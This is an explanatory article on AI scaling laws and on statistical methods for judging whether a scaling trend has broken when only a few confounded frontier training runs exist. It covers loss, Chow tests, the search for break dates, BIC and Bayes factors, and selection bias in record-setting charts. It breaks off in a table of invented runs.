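# Inferring a break in AI scaling trends from a few confounded frontier training runs

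## What is a scaling trend, and what counts as a break in it?

A scaling trend in artificial intelligence is a regular relation between the resources used to train a model and the model's performance. The best-studied case is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models have improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers trained them with more computation, and developers plan their most expensive projects expecting this to continue. Commentators have announced both slowdowns and speed-ups. The evidence is usually thin because a frontier run (a training run at or near the largest scale of its time) is so expensive that each developer makes only a few, and developers change many things besides scale between runs.

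Judging whether a trend has broken requires knowing which two quantities it relates and what its curve looks like when nothing has changed.

### Pretraining, post-training and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, starts with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. At each position in a very large body of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*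 (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model access that knowledge.

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token, on text that the developer kept out of training. Lower is better. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". With probabilities invented for the purpose, the sum goes like this:

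| Text so far | True next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.765, in units called nats. Raising e to this power gives the perplexity, about 15.9, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of 2.534. Small differences matter when the loss is averaged over millions of tokens. A fall of 0.1 nats means the typical probability on the true token (the geometric mean) has risen by about a tenth.

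The same number measures compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the minimum number of bits needed to encode the token for someone who has the same model, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

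Loss describes only the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that one cannot freely compare losses between model families, because different tokenizers and datasets produce different scores. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

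### The scaling-law formulas

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is roughly C = 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

OpenAI researchers made the first systematic study of how the loss of language models depends on this quantity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither the size of the model nor the supply of data held a run back, and the researchers divided the compute well between the two, the loss followed a power law:

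L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that sets the overall level. C₀ depends on the tokenizer and vocabulary, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, from any starting point. The law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues found that it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They found similar laws for model size (exponent 0.076) and data (0.095), while it hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

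Under the formula, loss approaches zero as compute grows. That cannot happen, because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways, so nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must eventually level off. Their laws for compute and for data contradicted each other at around 1.7 nats per token and a little under 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that this might be roughly the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in the text. Their guess relied on their finding that data needs to grow only slowly as compute grows, which later work overturned.

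Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added the floor to the formula for images, video and mathematical problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They split the loss into a reducible part, which falls as a power law, and an irreducible part, the floor, which is a constant that estimates the entropy of the data (its inherent unpredictability). They could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor for language. The floor is a property of the text rather than the model, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states formally.

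The form now in common use came from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

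Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which normally shrinks over a run. The older study had used the same schedule for every model, which made short training look worse than it is. With schedules matched to the length of each run, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. In the fitted formula, the loss penalty for limited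 data falls from about 0.22 for Gopher to 0.14 for Chinchilla, while the penalty for limited size rises from about 0.05 to 0.09, so the total falls from 0.27 to 0.23.

The 0.23 gap between Chinchilla and the floor depends on an estimate of the floor. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Under the new fit, Chinchilla is about 0.16 above the floor. The two fits used largely the same runs, but their estimates of how much further the loss could fall differ by nearly a third.

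The formula is also only an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because different experimental conditions can yield different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues found some curvature within their own experiments, where straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of their best runs differed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well, but that its forecasts for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. A frontier run may therefore miss its forecast because the extrapolation was poor, even if the way models respond to scale has not changed.

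### Diminishing returns in an intact law

Kaplan and colleagues used "diminishing returns" to describe the ordinary behaviour of their power laws, though people often take the phrase to mean that scaling has stopped working. From the beginning, each further 11% reduction in loss required ten times as much compute as the last.

If the loss has a floor, the percentage drop in total loss also shrinks with each tenfold increase in compute. The middle columns below show the total loss for a floor of 1.7 and a reducible part that starts at 1.0 and falls by 11% with each tenfold increase. That 11% corresponds to an exponent of 0.05, which comes from a fit without a floor, and fits that include one have steeper exponents. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible part falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), about 0.155, or 30% per tenfold increase, if a developer divides compute optimally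 between model size and data. The columns on the right start from Chinchilla's position under that fit.

| Compute | Loss (floor 1.7, exponent 0.05) | Fall from row above | Loss (floor 1.69, exponent 0.155) | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.70 | | 1.92 | |
| 10× | 2.59 | 4.0% | 1.85 | 3.6% |
| 100× | 2.49 | 3.7% | 1.80 | 2.6% |
| 1,000× | 2.41 | 3.5% | 1.77 | 1.9% |

Neither curve contains a break, but an observer who expected a constant percentage gain would see one in both, and would be especially confident about the curve on the right, where the gain halves in two steps. Subtracting the floor first and then checking whether the remainder still falls by the same proportion avoids this mistake. The result depends on the estimated floor, however, and the right-hand column ends at 1.77, below the floor of 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from the same experiments.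 Using the wrong floor can create an apparent break or hide a real one.

A smaller improvement in loss is not necessarily less useful. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had nearly reached its floor and trained them further to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size, following its own power law. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier made a similar point with a thought experiment in which random tokens are added to every text. The loss rises by a constant that no model can remove, and everything worth learning is in the small remainder.

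### Against compute and against the calendar

The formulas relate loss to compute for a fixed recipe, meaning the data mix, architecture, optimiser and schedule. Most public charts instead have dates on the horizontal axis, so their trends depend on how fast developers add compute and how fast they improve their recipes.

Researchers combine these two in the notion of effective compute, the compute that an older recipe would need to match a newer model's result. Suppose that compute grows by a factor g each year and that better recipes make each operation worth h times as much. Then the reducible loss falls, each year, to

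(g × h)^(−α)

of its previous value, where α is now the exponent for compute. Let α be 0.05, and let compute grow fourfold and efficiency 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute grows tenfold and the reducible loss falls by 11% a year. Now let the developer keep compute constant for one year, perhaps because a data centre is late, and catch up in the next with a sixteenfold increase. The reducible loss falls by 4.5% in the idle year and by 17% in the year after. On a calendar chart, progress has nearly quadrupled its speed. Plotted against effective compute, every point lies on the old line.

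The most discussed chart of late 2026 plots loss against calendar date. It shows the losses OpenAI published for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. One proposed explanation for the bend, from gw (2026) in the forum comment *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI applied two years of ordinary research all at once, then rapidly used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show how much of the bend is due to compute alone, though better training recipes would still move the points.

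### Two measures of capability

Loss measures only the base model, so claims about the finished product need another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, because a single benchmark is useful only until the best models approach full marks. The method uses models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, and rates a model higher if it does well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports that the scores rise in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses no information about dates or compute. The units are abstract, and models with similar loss can have different ECI scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and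 the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149.

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, and METR later gave 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure discussed in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Analysts plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line.

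The choice of measure can create a bend in a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant underlying rate would appear to improve quickly over the shorter horizons and then slow down.

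### Kinds of break

A structural break occurs when the parameters of the relationship that generates the data change at some date or scale. For a straight line, those parameters are its level and slope.

In a level shift, the line jumps once and then continues parallel to its old path. A better training recipe shifts a trend against compute this way if it cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. For example, the AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a publicly available base model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. If that factor held at every scale and the scaling exponent were 0.05, the reducible loss would be 18% lower at any given compute. A forecaster would lower the whole line by that amount and keep the slope the same.

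A slope change alters the rate of progress, so the old forecast's error grows every year. The two kinds of break overlap, because a temporary speedup leaves a level shift behind. If the time horizon doubles every four months for half a year and then returns to doubling every seven months, it stays about four and a half months ahead of the old line. A commenter on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expects a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Developers scaled it up quickly until it began to rival pretraining in compute, and if the boost stops there, the long-run trend shifts forward once, by less than a year.

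As the loss approaches its floor, the trend appears to change slope for the worse, even though no parameter of the trend has changed. After a true slope change, progress would continue at the lower rate, whereas near a floor it shrinks towards zero, and no budget will bring the loss below E. This limit applies only to that measure on that text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla at 0.67 bits per byte on general web pages and 0.34 on computer code, so a trend on code may level off at a loss too low to reach on web text.

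Finally, a run can miss the line because of poor settings, a fault or luck, and the next run returns to it. Five of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed had unusually high losses, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. All five had very little training data for their size, though nobody has established exactly what went wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped them from the main fit, which was easy to justify because hundreds of other runs showed where the line was.

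At the frontier, there may be only one new run to judge from. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and the newest model comes in at twice the trend value. If this is a temporary deviation, the horizon two years from now will be about 11 times today's trend value. If it is a level shift, the horizon will be about 22 times that value. The same reading today could also come from the doubling time having dropped to four months about nine months ago, in which case the horizon will be about 128 times today's trend value.

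## How is a break tested for when few runs lie after it?

Economists developed most tests for structural breaks with longer series in mind. A study of national output may use 150 quarterly figures with a suspected break somewhere in the middle, while a series of frontier runs may have a dozen points with the suspected break just before the last one.

All of the tests compare a null hypothesis, in which one line describes all the data, with an alternative in which the line changes somewhere. The alternative is more flexible and always fits at least as well, so the tests check whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. A researcher who tests at the 5% level sets the threshold, or critical value, so that the improvement in fit exceeds it in only 5% of series without a break.

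### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. Suppose a researcher has n runs and chose a possible break date before looking at the results. The researcher fits one line to all the runs and adds up the squared misses, which gives the residual sum of squares (RSS). Next the researcher splits the series at the date, fits a separate line to each part and adds up the squared misses again. Chow's statistic is

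F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 2k)]

where k is the number of parameters in each line, here two, a level and a slope. The top half is the improvement in fit per extra parameter and the bottom half is the scatter that remains. In large samples, k times F has a 5% critical value of 3.84 if one parameter may change and 5.99 if two may.

*estat sbknown*, a manual page for the statistics package Stata, gives an equivalent version that fits a single regression to the whole series, with extra terms that apply only from the break date. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients on these terms are zero. In this form, a researcher can let only the slope or only the level change, which saves a parameter.

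The split version needs enough runs on both sides. Some line passes exactly through any two points, so two later runs leave no scatter to measure, and one later run does not even determine a line. Estima's *Testing Stability Basics*, a software guide, offers Chow's predictive test for a subsample that is too short, usually the one at the end. The software in SAS's *Chow Tests* switches to it automatically when one part has fewer points than the model has parameters. The researcher fits the line to the earlier runs only, extends it, and measures how far the later runs fall from it:

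F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before) / m] / [RSS_before / (n₁ − k)]

Here n₁ is the number of earlier runs and m is the number of later runs. With a single later run, F is the square of the ratio of that run's prediction error to the standard error of the prediction.

This test requires stricter assumptions. Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, notes that it is valid only if the noise is normal, independent and identically distributed, and does not influence the explanatory variables. More earlier data does not relax these conditions, because the result depends on the noise in one or two late runs, which averaging cannot smooth away. For AI models, the assumptions about normality and the explanatory variables are both doubtful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked whether capability scores scatter normally around their fit, and one statistical test accepted normality while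 three others rejected it. If the horizontal axis is the calendar date, the noise can influence it, since a developer may hold back a disappointing model until more training has improved it.

### Ten earlier runs and up to three later ones

Suppose ten earlier runs, numbered 1 to 10 and equally spaced, lie around a straight line with residual scatter s. (With ten runs and two fitted parameters, s is the square root of RSS/8.) The researcher extends the line to run 11. The prediction can be wrong because run 11 has noise of its own, because the ten runs do not fix the height of the line exactly, and because they do not fix its slope exactly. The variances add up to

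s² × (1 + 1/10 + 5.5²/82.5) = 1.467 s²

where 5.5 is the distance from run 11 to the middle of the earlier runs and 82.5 is the sum of their squared distances from the middle. The standard error is the square root, 1.21s. With eight degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 2.31 standard errors, so run 11 must miss the line by about 2.8s before the researcher can reject the old trend. Even an unlimited supply of earlier runs would lower this only to 1.96s, since run 11 would still have its own noise.

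For example, if the series is time horizons on a logarithmic axis and a typical model lands about 30% off the trend (an invented figure), a miss of 2.8s is a factor of 2.1. So a model with twice the horizon that the trend predicts would narrowly fail to count as a departure.

More runs after the break help, but how much depends on the kind of break. The table covers the case where the researcher knows that the break came right after run 10 and whether it was a jump in level or a bend in slope.

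| Runs after the break | Smallest significant jump in level | Smallest significant change in slope, per step | True slope change that the test finds four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8s | 2.8s | 3.9s |
| 2 | 2.3s | 1.4s | 2.0s |
| 3 | 2.2s | 0.94s | 1.3s |

A change in slope moves the first later run by one unit, the second by two and the third by three, so the evidence builds up quickly as runs are added. A jump moves every later run by the same amount, and the smallest significant jump hardly falls with more runs. The last column is there because a true change of exactly the smallest significant size produces a significant result only about half the time.

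A slowdown is harder to detect than a speed-up of the same ratio. If the horizon doubles every seven months and runs come four months apart, normal progress is about 1.5s per step. If the pace then doubles, each step adds another 1.5s. The test will probably miss this after one run, detect it about half the time after two, and usually detect it after three, a year after the change. If the pace instead halves, each step loses only 0.75s. The total shortfall is still below the threshold after three runs, and the chance of detection reaches about one half only after the fourth.

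### One late run and three explanations

If run 11 lands 3s above the extended line, the predictive F is 6.1. This is above the critical value of 5.3, so the researcher rejects the old trend with a p-value of about 0.04. Like the doubled time horizon described earlier, the run might be an outlier, or the first sign of a level shift or a new slope.

An outlier, a level shift and a slope change at run 11 all give the same F statistic. Each adds one parameter to the regression, and fitting that parameter makes run 11 fit perfectly and leaves the same residuals for the first ten runs. The three terms are identical columns in the regression, with zeros for runs 1 to 10 and a one for run 11. No refinement of the test can separate them, because the columns don't differ until run 12. Choosing among them requires evidence from outside the series, such as knowledge that the developer changed its recipe.

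### Searching for the date

Researchers rarely know the date of a break in advance. Hansen (1992) explains that the standard theory of testing does not cover an unknown break date, because the date has no meaning if no break occurred. A researcher who picks a date arbitrarily, such as the midpoint, will miss most real breaks. Picking it from a plot tends to select the point that looks most like a break, and the usual critical values then no longer hold.

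Richard Quandt proposed a cleaner solution in 1960, which was to calculate the statistic at every possible date and keep the largest. Nobody knew the right critical value for that maximum until around 1990. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a corrected table, based on 100,000 simulations. These are the 5% values, next to those for a fixed date:

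| Parameters that may change | Date fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% of the series | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

The threshold is higher when searching for a break because each date tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent dates each had a 5% probability of a false alarm, at least one would produce one 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so a search raises the false-alarm rate by less than independent tests would, but the increase is still large. At a single fixed date, a statistic of 8.68 would have a p-value of about 0.003. Someone who searched the middle 70% of dates and kept the threshold of 3.84 would report a break in roughly a third of the series that had none.

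These values are only a guide for scaling trends. They hold for long series in which the explanatory variable has no trend, and Hansen warns that a different theory applies when it has one. Calendar time and the logarithm of compute both rise steadily. A researcher can get a better threshold by simulating many series without a break and searching each one the same way as the real series.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, searched 158 quarters of American output for the date with the strongest evidence of a break, measured by an F statistic. The textbook critical value for a change in the level and slope of the trend was 3.1, but the largest F exceeded it in 98% of 1,000 artificial series without a break. The correct threshold for the largest F was 10.2. Searching caused only part of the gap, because the textbook value was already too low for data of this kind. Even for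 a fixed date in mid-sample, the simulated threshold was 5.5. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, in early 1950. Its p-value was well below 1% by the textbook calculation and over 40% after Christiano allowed for the search.

Searching only the middle of a series also rules out the most recent dates, which matter most for AI. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) gives the standard condition that a break can come no later than (1 − ε)T, where T is the number of observations and ε is the fraction trimmed from each end. With ε at 15%, a series of 11 runs must have at least two after the break, a series of 20 at least three, and a series of 40 at least six. The search does not consider a break just before the newest run, however far that run lies from the line. Less trimming is possible, but the table shows that the critical value rises as the search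 approaches the ends, and in theory it rises without limit. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that tests without trimming usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

### Dates chosen after seeing the plot

An analyst may test for a break at the date of a known event instead of searching for the date. Hansen accepts this only if the analyst can argue that the choice of event did not depend on the data, and gives the oil shock of 1974 as a case where it did. Economists connect the shock with slower growth because growth slowed afterwards, so a test at 1974 uses a date that somebody has already found by looking at the data. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) makes the same point about the first oil shock and treats the date as unknown.

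The arrival of reasoning models is a similar date for AI. There is a plausible mechanism for a break at that point, but analysts also chose the date after seeing scores rise faster. Searching only a few years around an event still produces too many false alarms. When Christiano let the date vary only between 1973 and 1978, a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of around 20%.

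Checking each new release against the trend as it comes out is also a search, spread over time. If commentators apply a correct 5% test to each new frontier run, the probability of at least one false alarm over five releases is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To keep the total near 5%, they would have to test each release at 1%, and run 11 in the example would then need to miss the trend by 4.1s instead of 2.8s.

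### Several breaks, and the choice between lines

A series may have broken more than once. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 test as the most widely used for linear models. For a given number of breaks, the researcher finds the permitted break dates that minimise the total RSS. The researcher then tests no break against one, one against two, and so on, until an extra break brings no significant improvement. Most applications allow at most five breaks.

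Casini and Perron advise against applying the sequence mechanically because it can stop too early. If a series speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, a test for one break may find nothing even when a test for two breaks would detect them. They recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number of breaks up to a set limit. Their framework allows for noise whose variance changes or that carries over from one observation to the next, provided the researcher adjusts the statistic, but strong carry-over can still distort the results. The noise also must not accumulate indefinitely, as it would if each run started from where the last one ended.

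This method needs far more data than frontier runs supply. Five breaks would cut twelve runs into six pairs, and a separate line through each pair would fit the series perfectly.

Analysts of AI trends more often fit a hinge, two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and let a computer find the breakpoint that gives the best fit. METR used one for OpenAI's pretraining loss. To decide whether the hinge deserves its extra parameters, many use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does for one of its eight candidate curves. For lines with normal, independent noise, and leaving out constants,

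BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where k now counts every parameter in the model. The lower value wins. Each extra parameter costs ln n, so it must reduce the first term by more than that.

BIC's penalty for an extra parameter is small in a short series. With ten earlier runs and one later run (n = 11), it is 2.4, so BIC selects a break at the known date once run 11 misses by 1.7s. A miss that large happens by chance 20% of the time, so BIC has a 20% false-alarm rate here. If the analyst counts the break date as a second extra parameter, the miss must reach 2.5s. That lowers the false-alarm rate to 7% for a fixed date, but it still doesn't fully account for a search over dates.

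Simpler detection rules have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested one on artificial data, fitting a hinge to capability scores and counting an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but the data favored detection because they included dozens of new models a year. When the series contained no acceleration, the rule falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

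In an online discussion of METR's time-horizon trend, one user fitted both a straight line and a hinge to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons, and the hinge had the better BIC. The user then refitted thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Another participant objected that an analyst can always add a parameter to fit the last point exactly. The first user replied that BIC penalises the extra parameter. The critic still found the criterion arbitrary and suggested first stating subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of the straight line, then updating them on the data.

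The objection holds for short series with one late point, as the threshold of 1.7s shows. It applies less to the METR series, which had several models after the proposed break. Refitting the trend with models left out at random shows that no single model is responsible for the bend. However, thousands of refits of the same models add no new evidence and cannot reveal a fault shared by the whole series.

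### Stated odds

Under the critic's proposal, the analyst states the odds of a break before seeing run 11, then multiplies them by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed miss if there was a break, divided by its probability if there was none. To calculate the first probability, the analyst must also say how large a break would probably be.

Suppose the run misses by 2.8s, just enough for significance at 5%. If the analyst expects breaks of either sign with a typical size of three times the noise, the Bayes factor for a break is 2.5. If the typical size is ten times the noise, the factor drops to 1.15, because a hypothesis that allows very large breaks assigns little probability to a miss of about 2.8s. The factor is highest for a theory that predicted a miss of exactly 2.8s, but even then it is only 10. The table gives the resulting probability of a break.

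| Prior odds against a break | Typical break of 3 times the noise | Typical break of 10 times the noise | Exact size predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 71% | 54% | 91% |
| 4 to 1 | 38% | 22% | 71% |
| 20 to 1 | 11% | 5% | 33% |

The same run can give a probability anywhere from 5% to 91%. The rows differ more than the first two columns do, so two analysts are likely to disagree mainly about how often trends break, which can't be determined from this run. The table also groups all kinds of departure together. If the analyst expects outliers, level shifts and bends to move run 11 by similar amounts, the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1, and the run doesn't change their relative probabilities.

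Choosing the model with the lower BIC still relies on a prior, because it amounts to starting from even odds. Half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of a Bayes factor, with a particular assumption about the size of the break built in. For the miss of 2.8s, it implies a Bayes factor of 5 if the break date is not counted as a parameter and 1.5 if it is.

The same calculation works when the date of the break is unknown. *Bagel* (2026), which presents a method for monitoring a stream of data, models each observation as a baseline trend, plus a change that begins after an unknown time τ, plus independent normal noise of constant size. After t observations there are t candidates: no change, or a change at one of the t − 1 earlier times. An analyst gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that candidate, and rescales the results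 so that they add to one. No trimming is necessary, and the candidates include a break just before the newest run. But the evidence for that candidate still comes from a single run, so the answer is as sensitive as those in the table.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four smooth curves to METR's results on individual tasks. All four fit the existing data about equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years, the 95% interval was mid-2031 to late 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and mid-2028 to early 2032 with a quadratic. In a reply, Korenblit added a line with one break. The estimated break was in early 2024 and the slope rose more than sevenfold, but the evidence that any break exists was weak. The broken line received only 64% of the weight in a two-model blend chosen to predict as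 well as possible, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

### Letting the earlier runs set the threshold

Andrews designed a test for a break at the very end of a series. The researcher calculates how far the last m runs deviate from the trend, where m can be as small as one, then does the same for every stretch of m consecutive earlier runs. If the last stretch's deviation is larger than 95% of the earlier ones, the researcher reports a break. The noise need not be normal or independent from one run to the next, but it must behave the same way throughout the series before the break.

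Comparing the later run's miss with those of earlier runs suits AI models, because nobody can describe their noise with confidence, but it requires enough earlier runs. With ten earlier runs and one later run, the later run has roughly a 1 in 11 chance of showing the largest miss by luck. The p-value therefore cannot fall much below 9%, even if the run lies 20s from the line. To reach 5%, the researcher needs about 19 earlier runs. The predictive Chow test can reach 5% with ten only because it assumes a normal distribution and uses it to estimate the probability of a miss far larger than any in the earlier runs.

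Adding earlier runs solves this problem, but a test with a fixed number of late observations is still inconsistent, as McCracken (2012) points out in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, meaning that its chance of finding a real break does not approach certainty as the series grows. Such tests can still have reasonable power in simulations. McCracken shows that a test can become consistent if the number of observations after the break also grows, even if they remain a shrinking share of the whole. For frontier runs, getting more of these observations means waiting for the next few models.

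### Releases that share a base model

All these calculations count each model as separate evidence. But developers often release several models built on one base model, with different post-training. If the pretraining run went unusually well, all of those releases will lie above the trend.

Suppose runs 11 to 13 in the example are three releases from one base model and share all of their noise, but the researcher tests for a level shift as if they were independent. The shared noise looks like a consistent jump, and the close agreement between the releases makes the scatter look smaller than it is. The nominal 5% test then gives a false alarm about 16% of the time. Real releases would share only part of their noise, so the false alarm rate would be lower, but still above 5%.

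Econometricians correct for dependent noise by estimating how strongly neighbouring observations move together, but three late points are far too few for that estimate. It is safer to treat all releases from one base model as a single observation. Many apparent confirmations of a break would then disappear. Three later releases from one base model, for example, would count as one observation, so the 2.8s threshold in the first row of the earlier table would apply. Post-training can also cause a break of its own, and an analyst looking for one has good reason to keep the releases separate. The analyst should then compare them with other base models that received the same post-training, because releases from one base model cannot show how much of the gain was luck in pretraining.

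### Records as a selected sample

Many trend charts include only models that scored strictly higher than all previous releases. Epoch AI describes this as its own default and METR's in earlier analyses. A model whose measured score happens to exceed its true ability is more likely to set a record, so the noise among record-setters tends to be positive, whereas all the standard tests assume it is centred on zero.

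The bias also grows with the number of releases. Suppose all the models released in a given quarter have the same true ability, and their measured scores are normally distributed around it with standard deviation s. On average, the best of two models will score 0.56s above the true ability, and the best of ten will score 1.54s above it. If developers go from two releases a quarter to ten, the best score in a quarter will be about 1s higher on average, even if the models are no better. Someone testing for a break would see a jump when the number of releases increased.

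A related problem is that more frequent releases automatically look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI draws straight lines between successive records and takes a value for every day. It also repeats its analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The numbered series is the better check on selection. The daily series fills the gaps between records but still relies on the same lucky record-setters, and its hundreds of values contain no more information than the few releases behind them.

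Selection also affects tests for slowdowns. A series of record-setting models leaves out any model that falls short of the previous record, so it cannot contain the low point that would indicate a slowdown. The shortfall shows up only as a longer wait for the next record. To find out whether a large run fell below the trend, an analyst must therefore add it back to the series, along with every other run of similar scale that failed to set a record.

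## Why can a run's result not be traced to one cause?

Suppose a new frontier run lands well below its trend and later runs confirm the break. The tests can date the break, but they relate results to only one variable, either time or compute. To find out whether scaling has weakened, an analyst has to separate the effect of compute from that of everything else that changed.

### Causes that change together

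The simplest model of a run's result is a sum of effects:

result = baseline + compute + data + architecture + post-training + noise

Adding the effects together is reasonable on a logarithmic scale, because causes that multiply effective compute add up in its logarithm. Econometricians say that data identify an effect if only one value of the effect is compatible with the data. In the five invented runs below, the developer improves everything at once, and the data identify none of the four effects.

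| Run | Compute | Data | Architecture | Post-training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | version 1 | version 1 | version 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10× | version 2 | version 2 | version 2 | 110 |
| 3 | 100× | version 3 | version 3 | version 3 | 120 |
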